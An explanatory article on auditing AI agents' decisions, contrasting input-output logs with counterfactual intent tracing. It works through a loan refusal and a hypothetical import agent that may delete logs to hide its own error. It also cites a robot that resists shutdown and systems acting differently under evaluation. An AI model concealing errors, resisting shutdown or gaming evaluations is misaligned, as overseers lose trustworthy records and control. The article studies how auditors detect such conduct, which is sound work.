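# Intent tracing and input-output log review in the audit of AI decisions

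## What is intent tracing, and how does it differ from reviewing logs?

Intent tracing is the attempt to establish, from records and tests, the purpose and reasons behind an AI system's decision. It is one way to audit the system, which means checking it systematically against some claim, rule or expectation. The more familiar way is to review an input-output log, which records the system's inputs and outputs, with times and identities, but not the reasons for the outputs. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, takes a similar definition of an audit from a recent book on the subject and counts examining input-output pairs among the most typical methods. The two approaches can lead an auditor to different verdicts on the same decision.

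### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman's application for a £12,000 loan. The system is an agent that runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to produce text in reply to text. An agent applies the model to a task by using its output to trigger actions in other software. Each action is a tool call, which is a request from the agent to another program, such as a request to fetch a credit file or send a letter.

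The input-output log of the refusal contains an application number, the woman's completed form, the model version, the word "declined" and two timestamps forty seconds apart. An auditor can use it to confirm that the bank processed the application, used the model it claims to have used, and correctly reported the system's answer in its letter. With several thousand such entries, the auditor could also compare refusal rates between districts or age groups. But the entry for this applicant doesn't include the grounds for her refusal.

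The execution trace records the steps between input and output. The agent fetched her credit file, retrieved the bank's lending policy and called an affordability calculator, which put her debt repayments, including the new loan, at 43 per cent of her income. The policy permits the agent to decline any application above 40 per cent. No loan officer approved the refusal. The auditor now knows what information the agent had and the order in which it received it. It is natural to guess that the agent refused the loan because of the 43 per cent figure, but the trace does not confirm this.

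A record of reasons would come closer to explaining the decision. In this case it might contain a log field reading "debt ratio above limit" and the model's chain of thought, which is the working a language model writes out before it answers or acts. Both are stated reasons, meaning reasons the system itself gives for its decision. A more ambitious record could also include the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes the application, but nobody can read a reason directly from them.

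James Alan Miller, an editor at TechTarget, makes a similar distinction for business software between an "audit trail" and a "decision trail". His audit trail covers what happened, when, who did it and whether anyone approved it. His decision trail adds the evidence available, what the AI did with that evidence, which policy applied and what the human reviewer saw. The last item matters because if a loan officer had signed off the refusal after seeing only the debt ratio, the signature would be poor evidence that anyone had reviewed the case.

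Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) explains that the Act classes credit application scoring as high-risk, and that Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 12 sets out purposes for the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in operation, but prescribes no particular fields. On this reading, Article 12 itself does not require the bank to keep a field for reasons.

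### Three uses of the term

"Intent tracing" has no standard definition. The closest is a glossary entry, *Agent intent tracing*, from NHIMG, a group that publishes on the security of service accounts and other machine identities. The entry defines it as preserving a trustworthy chain from an agent's instruction, through its context, retrieved data and tool calls, to the action it took, though NHIMG notes that vendors define the term differently. In one of its examples, a support agent refunds a customer after retrieving a policy exception, and the trace shows the original prompt, the policy check and the approval path. An execution trace could contain all of this. It would make the refund understandable, but it wouldn't establish that the exception caused the agent to issue it.

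Much of the confusion comes from the fact that people use this term, and its near relatives, for three jobs that need different evidence.

Intent tracing can mean checking an action against its delegated purpose, which is what the people responsible asked or authorised the system to do. The intent in this sense belongs to humans. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a work in progress submitted to the body that develops internet standards, uses "intent" this way, for such things as a user's prompts and approvals. It describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To find out which of the three agents was at fault, the user needs records that connect the request to each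 handover. A payment log that shows only "payment executed" does not provide that connection. Under the proposal, each party records its own conduct, and a shared identifier links the records.

Tracing an action back to a human's instruction does not require looking inside the model. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a manifesto that calls for a clear causal chain from human delegation to final action, raises the research question of whether records of that chain can make agents accountable without full interpretability of the model. For delegated purpose, they plausibly can, because a log can record both the instruction and the action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets a comparable standard, under which the record should be enough to determine what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. A record could meet that standard without showing why the decision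 was made.

Guidance for companies often treats collecting an AI system's stated reasons as a matter of adding a field to the log. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of information security, lists "model reasoning" alongside the input, output and timestamps. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, a control for financial firms, calls for capturing all agent actions, reasoning processes and decision factors. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes an audit trail that covers why an agent decided to act as well as what it did. However, the entry its sample code writes before each action contains a time, session, function name and phase marker, but not the reason, which has to come from a separately recorded reasoning chain.

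A model writes its own account of its reasoning, and that account may not match what produced the decision. Listing this reasoning alongside timestamps makes the two look like the same kind of fact, even though timestamps come from a clock that runs independently of the model.

**Finding operative reasons.** An operative reason is the consideration that actually caused a decision, so changing it would have changed the decision. An auditor cannot look this up, because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The most direct test is counterfactual, which means rerunning the decision with one thing changed. The operative reason would matter a great deal in an example from *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018), where a credit model could learn that the quality of a borrower's clothing correlates with income, and so with repayment. Even if the correlation is strong, nice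 clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll thinks a critical evaluation should reject such a model. He is also wary of explanations as a remedy, since they can become "just-so" stories that lend credibility to a false account. He would rather have the people who run a system disclose the assumptions and choices behind it.

The £12,000 refusal can pass the check against delegated purpose and still have an operative reason that the bank would never defend. The agent had authority to decline applicants with debt ratios above 40 per cent, this applicant's ratio was 43 per cent, and the stated reason cites that figure correctly. The auditor can test that reason by rerunning the application with one detail changed at a time, repeating each test because a language model's answers can vary between runs. Suppose the agent still refuses when only the debt ratio is lowered, to 35 per cent,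 but approves when only the postcode is changed. The postcode was then an operative reason and the debt ratio was not, although the ratio alone gave the agent authority to refuse.

It seems right that a fuller statement of the delegated purpose would have caught the problem, since the bank's instructions must have ruled out refusal by postcode, at least implicitly. But that rule concerns the reasons for a decision, so the auditor could apply it only after running the test. A better argument for log review is that comparing refusal rates across postcodes, among applicants with similar debts, might well have raised the same suspicion without tracing. That comparison would have shown a pattern across many applicants, but not whether this particular woman was refused because of where she lives.

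### Earlier proposals

These problems are older than agents that run on language models. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, asked outright how anyone is to judge the intent of a piece of software. Their answer moves much of the question from the software to the people who commission it. Those people declare the purpose and the rules before the system goes into use, and technical tools let others verify afterwards that the system kept to them. The goal is what they call procedural regularity:

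- The same rule produced every decision.
- The operator fixed and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controls any random element.

With cryptographic methods a bank could prove all this while keeping its underwriting formula secret.

They describe audits that look only at inputs and outputs as the least powerful of the available methods. In one experiment they cite, researchers changed a user's stated gender and found that the online job advertisements changed too. This showed a causal effect, but the researchers could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the result would hold beyond their data.

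Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objected that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code, so no technical guarantee about the decision process can rule it out. She saw more value in auditing the effects of decisions. This is a serious objection, because a bank might prove that it applied one formula to every applicant even though the formula carried forward old discrimination. Kroll and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. They also note that with machine learning, the source code shows the learning method but not the rule the system derived from its data. Their scheme is even harder to apply to an agent, which works out many of its steps only after it receives a case, so there is less of a rule to declare beforehand.

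Robotics supplied a different model based on accident investigation. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal status so that investigators could discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard that covers sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. If engineers wrote the robot's control rules by hand, they can trace a recorded control decision to a rule they can read. They can't do this with a neural network's activations, although those are also internal status data.

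*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), the broadest of the early schemes, draws on how English courts review the decisions of public bodies. The courts generally examine whether the process was proper, not whether the outcome was right. One requirement is that the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so Cobbe and her co-authors want records from every stage of a system's life, from why an organisation commissioned it, through building and using the model, to any later investigation. They want these records selected carefully, because an incomplete record can misdirect blame and too much material can hide what matters.

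A reviewer working this way could test for irrelevant considerations without understanding the model, by looking at which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on and what went into the particular decision. For the refused loan, that means noticing a postcode on the form and asking the bank why it was there. This takes little effort and is often enough, though Cobbe and colleagues themselves point out that one factor can stand in for another. It also works best when the inputs are few and chosen in advance. An agent that reads a whole credit file takes in old addresses along with everything else.

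By 2026, guidance had moved towards recording an agent's reasoning. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Its auditability principle is that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. The report asks developers to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and reasoning traces showing how the agent broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

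A developer can save a rejected plan, such as referring the applicant to a loan officer, if the model wrote it down. Whether a retrieved document influenced the decision is a question of cause and effect. If the agent writes that the credit file influenced it, the developer has another stated reason, but only a test can show whether the file actually affected the decision.

Keeping such records requires storage and engineering work and sacrifices some privacy, as NHIMG acknowledges. A bank that kept them might hope to rely on its agents' recorded reasons and stop comparing refusal rates across districts. It could safely do so only if recorded reasons are good enough evidence to replace the review of results, rather than just supplement it.

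## What separates intent from action in an audit?

Recorded reasons can be good or bad evidence of intent only if a claim about intent has a definite meaning. An action is an event that a particular account carries out at a particular time, and a log can record it in one line. An intent is a claim about what the action was for, and two agents can run the same command for different purposes.

Suppose a company uses an agent to import sales data into a database, and the agent deletes a folder of log files when the disk is nearly full. An hour earlier, it had imported one region's figures twice, and the deleted logs recorded the error. The agent may have deleted the files to free disk space or to hide its error, and the execution trace is consistent with both motives. A larger disk and a rule protecting the logs will probably fix the problem if the agent wanted space, but if it was hiding an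 error, the company has reason to doubt every other record the agent could have altered.

An intended outcome is one kind of operative reason, an expected result that caused the decision. The applicant's postcode in the loan case was an operative reason of another kind. It caused the refusal, but it was a fact about her and not something the agent was trying to bring about.

### Aims, side effects and mistakes

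If an agent deletes files to free up space and an error record is lost with them, the free space was its aim and the loss of the record was a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car with it. Bob knew the car would burn. He would have left the garage alone if the insurer had been going to pay him anyway, but he would still have burned it if the car had been certain to burn anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

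Direct intent covers what someone aims to bring about. Lawyers also use a wider notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects. In this wider sense, a person who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it also intends the deaths of those on board. If an agent deletes a file and an error record is lost with it, an auditor who reports that the agent "did not intend" the loss should say which notion the report uses. The execution trace can help establish whether the agent foresaw the loss, because it may show whether the agent had opened the file before deleting it.

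The deletion could also have been a mistake, if the agent believed the folder held temporary files. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. On the way, he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. Judging intent therefore requires knowing what the agent believed as well as what it did.

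Sometimes the mistake lies in the data behind many decisions. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose AI system quotes higher premiums in some parts of town. An auditor confirms the pattern with a set of test applications, then uses access to the company's systems to trace it to old data from a time when those areas had more young drivers and more reported accidents. Nobody aimed to overcharge the residents, and the auditor recommends better control over data and development.

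### A causal definition of intent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention with causal models, as do Ward and colleagues. A causal model is a set of variables, such as whether the agent deletes the logs and whether the disk has free space, with equations for how some affect others. The modeller can fix a variable at a chosen value and work out what would follow. Both accounts represent the agent's beliefs as probabilities over the ways the world might be, and its preferences as a utility function, which gives each complete outcome a score.

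Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with the action itself. An agent intended action *a* if it had at least one alternative and expected *a* to score at least as well as every alternative. Someone who has an epileptic seizure fails this condition, because they could not have done otherwise. For outcomes, the rough idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In simplified symbols, an agent intends to affect the outcomes in a set *Y* by doing *a* if, for some alternative action *a′*,

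EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *Y* fixed at *Y(a)*)

and no smaller part of *Y* meets the same condition. EU is expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs, and *Y(a)* is the value that *Y* would take if the agent did *a*. In words, suppose the agent gets for free what the action would have achieved. If some alternative is then at least as good, those outcomes were its reason for acting. The requirement that *Y* contain nothing superfluous keeps side effects out. Without it, Bob's insurance money and Alice's burnt car would pass the test as a pair.

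An agent can intend to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require the intended result to be the best of those the agent thought possible.

Ward and colleagues found a fault in this addition. They describe a recommender system that tries to maximise how long a user watches. Its best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the system has no way of causing. Under the 2018 definition the system intends the user to watch only in that case. Under their own definition, an agent intends an outcome only in the settings where its choice makes the difference, a setting being one way that chance might fall:

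EU(*π*) ≤ EU(*π′*, with *Y* fixed at *Y(π)* in settings *W*)

Here *π* is the agent's policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation, and *π′* is an alternative policy. Neither *Y* nor *W* may contain anything unnecessary. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome in this sense only if, according to its own model of the world, its decision caused that outcome. An auditor can therefore rule out intent for any outcome that the agent did not believe it could influence.

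The definition also covers the steps an agent takes towards its goal. In another of their examples, a robot whose job is to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, to work the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. In an audit, the worrying intention may well be a step like resisting shutdown, even when the final goal is harmless.

An auditor rarely has direct access to a system's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues give a version that relies on behaviour:

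Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*, with *Y* fixed at *Y(π)* in settings *W*)

Γ(*M*) is the policy the system adopts in environment *M*. The auditor guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behavior. If it does, and again nothing in *Y* or *W* is unnecessary, the system intended the outcome. The two versions agree if the system finds the best policy in every altered environment and chooses its original policy only when it is strictly better than the alternative.

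The video game CoinRun shows how much a test of this kind can add to a log. Its levels normally have a coin at the far right end. An agent trained on these levels reaches the coin repeatedly, so a log of its games would suggest that it was trying to get coins. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for the agent's route. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

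### Testing the deleted logs

The same reasoning works for the deleted logs. Suppose free space is worth 10 to the agent, losing the error record is worth nothing, and the effort of deleting the files subtracts 1. Deleting scores 9 and leaving the files alone scores 0. If the space were guaranteed either way, leaving them would score 10, more than 9, so the agent intended to free space. If the loss of the record were guaranteed either way, leaving them would still score 0, so the agent did not intend to hide the error. Swapping the two values swaps the verdicts, but deleting still scores 9 and the log contains the same line.

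An auditor can turn these guarantees into test conditions. If the disk is empty, the space is available whatever the agent does. If the import ran without errors, the logs contain no error record whether or not the agent deletes them. The table lists the predictions of five hypotheses.

| What the deletion was for | Disk full, error made | Disk empty, error made | Disk full, no error | Disk empty, no error |
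|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeing space | Deletes | Leaves | Deletes | Leaves |
| Hiding the error | Deletes | Deletes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Both, and either was enough | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Leaves |
| Both, and neither was enough alone | Deletes | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Neither, such as a routine clean-up | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |

All five explanations fit what happened that night. Testing with an empty disk after an error, and with a full disk after a clean import, separates the two single motives from each other and from both kinds of mixed motive. The auditor needs the last column to tell an agent with two sufficient reasons from one that clears its logs after every job. The table does not cover mistakes. An agent that mistook the logs for temporary files could behave just like one that knowingly deleted logs to save space. The auditor should therefore also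 tell the agent what the folder contains and see whether it still deletes the logs.

The verdict on intent can depend on which alternative the auditor compares the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both the money and the impression. Compared with another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. Similarly, suppose the agent deleted the logs both to free space and to conceal their contents, that either motive was enough, and that clearing a cache would have freed just as much space. Compared with doing nothing, it intended both outcomes. Compared with clearing the cache, concealment is the only reason left for choosing the logs. The second comparison is probably more useful to an auditor because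 it helps explain why the agent chose these particular files.

An auditor's finding about intent also depends on which outcomes the model treats as separate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. The person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death if "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, but intends both if the model combines them into one. Similarly, if the auditor of the deleted logs treats "the files are gone" and "nobody can trace the error" as one outcome, then even the agent that only wanted space intended to make the error untraceable, because removing the files was its means of freeing space. The model should keep these outcomes separate, since the error might still be traceable after the files are gone,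 for instance if another system holds a copy of the error record.

A further problem is that an instruction meant to change one thing may change several. Ward and colleagues tried their test on the 2023 language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to seek emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that the model had intended to get the user medical help.

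But the model also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made the model recognise what the text was about, or may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

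Telling the import agent that its operators already knew about the error would cause a similar problem. The message would remove the point of hiding the error, but it would also suggest that somebody was watching. An auditor can avoid giving that hint by rerunning the task without the error.

### How financial auditors test intent

Auditors of company accounts already have to judge intent without rerunning the decision. ISA 540, the international standard on auditing accounting estimates, covers estimates that depend on what a company's management intends to do. For example, a factory's value in the accounts might depend on whether the company plans to keep running it or sell it.

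The guidance in ISA 540, which the Philippine Professional Regulation Commission (2020) reproduces, covers management's ability to carry out a plan as well as its intent. It suggests that auditors:

- review whether management has carried out its stated intentions in the past;
- inspect written plans, budgets, authorisations and minutes;
- ask management for its reasons;
- look at what happened after the date of the accounts;
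- consider whether finances, existing commitments or the law would stand in the way;
- check for any documentation that the accounting rules require.

Auditors use professional judgment to decide how much evidence to collect. The Financial Reporting Council, which sets auditing standards in the United Kingdom, has its own version of ISA 540, currently *ISA (UK) 540* (2025).

Most of these checks also apply to an agent's intent, although they concern what management will do in future and the causal definitions concern the purpose with which an agent acted. The check on ability applies best, because an agent without permission to delete files could not have planned to clear the logs itself, and an agent that never received the error message could not have acted to hide that error.

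Past conduct is useful if the agent had the same model, instructions and tools at the time. A new model version makes past conduct less informative, much as a change of management does at a company. Auditors of AI systems have one large advantage because they can run the agent again under controlled conditions and examine what it does.

Later events can also help distinguish between the hypotheses. An agent that deleted files to free space should have little reason to delete more once it had enough. If the import agent later deleted a backup of the same error record when the disk was only 40 per cent full, a shortage of space would be a poor explanation.

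The value of a document as evidence depends on who wrote it. A manager's written authorisation is good evidence of the delegated purpose. A model's own plan is weaker evidence than a company budget, because a budget commits other people, who will notice if management departs from it. Asking for reasons is the audit method that transfers least well from people to models. A director can remember a decision and may face penalties for misleading an auditor, whereas a model asked why it deleted the files only produces another stated reason. The auditor can still usefully question the people who configured the agent.

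ISA 540 also describes a sign of bias in which management works out a reasonable range for each of several assumptions, then always picks the end that gives the most favourable result. The pattern is suspicious even though each choice is defensible. An auditor could look for the same thing in an agent's records, for example dozens of reasonable-looking decisions about which files to keep that all removed traces of the agent's own errors. Such a pattern would be evidence of intent, and an auditor could find it through ordinary log review.

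Under some accounting rules, intent doesn't count. Fair value estimates, for example, often can't reflect management's plans, because the assumptions must be those that market participants would use.

### Reasons and results in discrimination law

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, so a claim depends on the reason for the decision. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. Such a claim depends on the rule's results, and the absence of a bad motive is no defence.

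Under these categories, the evidence needed about the refused £12,000 loan would depend on the claim. An impact claim would naturally start with a comparison of refusal rates between groups. For a treatment claim, the applicant would have to show that the postcode caused the refusal and also connect the postcode with a protected characteristic, for example by showing that the bank used it as a stand-in for race. A counterfactual test on the model could not establish that connection, which depends on the bank's purpose.

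Results alone can cause an organisation trouble. Lu (2026), in *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution?*, describes a European bank whose monitoring found that a new credit model was declining more applicants from certain urban postcodes, even after allowing for income and credit history. The bank had recently promised its regulators it would support those neighbourhoods. Its executives could see the conflict with that promise before anyone had explained the model's decisions.

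Lu also reports that in November 2025 France's equality regulator found indirect gender discrimination in how Facebook's algorithm delivered job ads. The regulator cited differences in who saw the ads for particular roles. According to Lu, it examined outputs and did not debate intent. Indirect discrimination is roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact.

Federal enforcement in the United States has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims over discrimination at work, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has expressly provided for such claims since 1991. If agencies concentrate on disparate treatment, evidence about the reasons for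 a decision becomes more important in the cases they bring.

Rules about reasons can also miss harm that builds up across many decisions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that potentially billions of AI agents could rapidly make individually harmless decisions whose combined effect is destructive. An auditor who traced the intent behind each decision might find nothing wrong with any of them.

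### Auditing a system that may have no intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, and that looking for them is the wrong approach to liability. Many areas of law make liability depend on a state of mind, so a company that hands a task to software without one might escape liability for conduct that would have been unlawful if an employee had done it.

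To close this gap, they turn to methods the law already uses when intent is hard to determine or there is no single mind to examine. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can hold the people responsible to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of intent. In their view, humans are always the real parties, and nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

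Ayres and Balkin also ask why the law ever looks for actual states of mind, which are hard to prove. Part of their answer is that objective standards can discourage innocent behaviour. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in an online threats case must prove the defendant understood the threatening effect of the statements, because a stricter rule might frighten people out of lawful speech. An AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. A subjective test lets some harmful conduct go unpunished, and the usual justification for accepting this does not apply to an AI program.

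This argument is strong in the case of the deleted logs. The company gave an agent permission to delete records that the company might later need, when a reasonable operator would have protected them. The company is responsible for losing them whether or not the agent was hiding anything. Investigating the agent's purpose could delay the obvious fix, or give the company an excuse if the purpose turned out to be innocent.

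*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects even to the limited role that Ayres and Balkin give to intention. It criticises them and other legal scholars for applying a "duck test" to software, and argues that a program can look and act like an agent without being one in the legal sense.

The behavioural definition avoids much of this dispute because it concerns how the agent would behave under different conditions, not its mental states. If the agent deleted the logs only to hide an error, it would have deleted them even with plenty of free disk space, and it would have left them alone if the import had produced no errors. Either prediction could turn out to be false.

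Such findings also matter under an objective standard, because what an operator can reasonably foresee depends on what the system tends to do. An operator who learns that an agent removes evidence of its errors has to take precautions that a disk space shortage would not require, such as keeping records where the agent cannot reach them. Presuming that the agent intended every foreseeable consequence may help decide who should pay for the damage. But it doesn't help an engineer decide what to repair, because it counts both the freed space and the lost record as intended.

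The drawback of such a thin definition is that it applies to many systems. A thermostat turns the heating off when the sun warms the room, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition is very broad. They consider it more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent, and they say it is unclear how well language models fit that description. A finding of intent under this definition should guide what people expect from a system, but it does not justify blaming the system as one would blame a person who hid a mistake.

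In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose measuring how closely a system resembles an intentional actor by scoring it from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence over time and coherence, then averaging the scores. A hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts gets about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest of five levels. They suggest that a lawyer should have to approve the key clauses it drafts.

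They present the scheme as a proposal that still needs validation and warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use. Even a reliable score would describe only the system's general tendency to pursue goals and would not identify the goal behind the deletion at 03:12.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) sets out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the paper separates an AI system's legal status from the question of who is responsible for its conduct. That could be its developer, deployer, integrator or user.

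### Whose intent?

An auditor who reports a finding about intent should state whose intent it was, because the people involved and the system may have had different purposes. Suppose the user of the import agent was an analyst who asked for sales figures by morning. The deployer was the company's operations team, which told the agent to keep the disk below 80 per cent full and gave it permission to delete files. The developer was the firm that trained the model. The auditor should find the analyst's purpose in the prompt and the operations team's purpose in the agent's configuration and approvals. The auditor would need documents about training to establish the developer's purpose, and the best evidence of the system's own reasons would be tests like those in the table.

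Suppose also that the developer, wanting only reliable software, had trained the model with rewards for runs that ended with few errors in the logs. Deleting a log would have raised the reward just as avoiding an error did, so the model could have learned to delete logs after making errors. It would then have acted to hide an error although no human involved intended concealment.

Chiappetta and Mahari call this sort of situation an attribution failure. The developer may lack the state of mind the law requires, the user may be too far removed from the decision, and the system cannot bear legal duties. Ayres and Balkin would give each party duties that match its role. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test for risks and build in safeguards. Those who employ an AI program would have to make sure it was properly trained and regulated, and users would have to take reasonable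 steps to check its output before publishing it. On this view, the developer that rewarded clean logs could be liable for careless design even though it never wanted anyone to hide an error.

Human intent still matters under their scheme. If someone prompts a model to produce defamatory claims about a public figure and then publishes them, Ayres and Balkin would have the law treat this as actual malice, which in US law normally means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. The prompt and the decision to publish are the evidence of malice. Similarly, if a manager had told the import agent to clear its logs before an inspection, the record of that instruction would be the main evidence of concealment, and the agent's reasons would hardly matter.

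## Why can the same log fit different reasons?

Suppose a bank's log covers 1,000 loan applications. The bank's system refused 300 applicants, all of whom had high debts and lived in a postcode on a certain list. It approved the other 700, who had neither feature. A rule that refuses anyone with high debts would reproduce all 1,000 decisions, and so would a rule that refuses anyone from a listed postcode.

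Two more rules also fit the log, one that refuses applicants only when both features are present and one that refuses them when either is. The four rules give different results only for kinds of applicant that never appear in the log.

| Rule | High debt, listed postcode (300 in log) | High debt, unlisted postcode (none) | Low debt, listed postcode (none) | Low debt, unlisted postcode (700 in log) |
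|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse high debt | Refuses | Refuses | Approves | Approves |
| Refuse listed postcodes | Refuses | Approves | Refuses | Approves |
| Refuse only if both apply | Refuses | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Refuse if either applies | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Approves |

A log of 100,000 applications would be no better if it contained the same two kinds of people. An auditor could instead submit 50 invented applications with high debt and an unlisted postcode. The system would refuse all 50 if it used the debt rule, but none if it used the postcode rule. If it approves all 50, the auditor can discard the debt rule and the "either" rule. Another 50 applications, this time with low debt and a listed postcode, would distinguish between the two remaining rules.

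In the log, high debt and a listed postcode always came together. The experiment works because the auditor sets debt and postcode separately and keeps income, age and employment the same.

Real logs are rarely so tidy, and sometimes they contain the missing cases by luck. Suppose 20 applicants had high debts and an unlisted postcode, and the system approved 15 of them. Those approvals count against a strict debt rule, but the 15 people may also have had higher incomes or steadier jobs. An auditor can adjust for such differences if the bank recorded them, but not for details in a credit file that the system saw and the log left out.

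Even a perfect experiment with test applications cannot reveal the purpose of a postcode rule. Someone at the bank might have drawn up the list of postcodes because the areas flood, because a fraud ring had used addresses there, or because they wanted to keep out an ethnic group. A fixed list produces the same refusals in each case, so the auditor would have to find out who compiled it and what they wrote about it at the time. If a model learned the rule from old lending data, the rule may have had no purpose.

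### Inferring goals from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Its results show how much of the ambiguity in the lending log is common to behavioural evidence in general.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. They considered an agent that moves between states by taking actions, where the observer knows the probability of each move. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition for a policy *π* like this:

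(*P<sub>π</sub>* − *P<sub>a</sub>*)(*I* − *γP<sub>π</sub>*)<sup>−1</sup>*R* ≥ 0 for every action *a*

*R* lists the reward for each state, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *P<sub>a</sub>* holds the probabilities of moving between states under action *a*, *P<sub>π</sub>* holds them under the policy, and *I* is the identity matrix. The expression (*I* − *γP<sub>π</sub>*)<sup>−1</sup>*R* gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The condition therefore requires that no other action lead, on average, to a better next state.

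Many different rewards usually make the observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. This gives a definite answer, but the analyst chooses that criterion, and the behaviour does not determine it. The ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the entire policy and the agent acts optimally, so it is not due to a shortage of data.

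Amin and Singh studied how far experiments could reduce this ambiguity and found that some of it always remains. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for its four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards in this way doesn't change which actions are best. Observers also can't rule out a constant reward, since any behaviour would be optimal under it. Apart from these ambiguities, observers who can choose how actions lead from state to state can recover the reward after a small number of experiments. The proof assumes an optimal agent whose reward stays the same. An auditor of the lending system has less freedom, because they can invent applicants but probably can't change how a refusal affects the bank.

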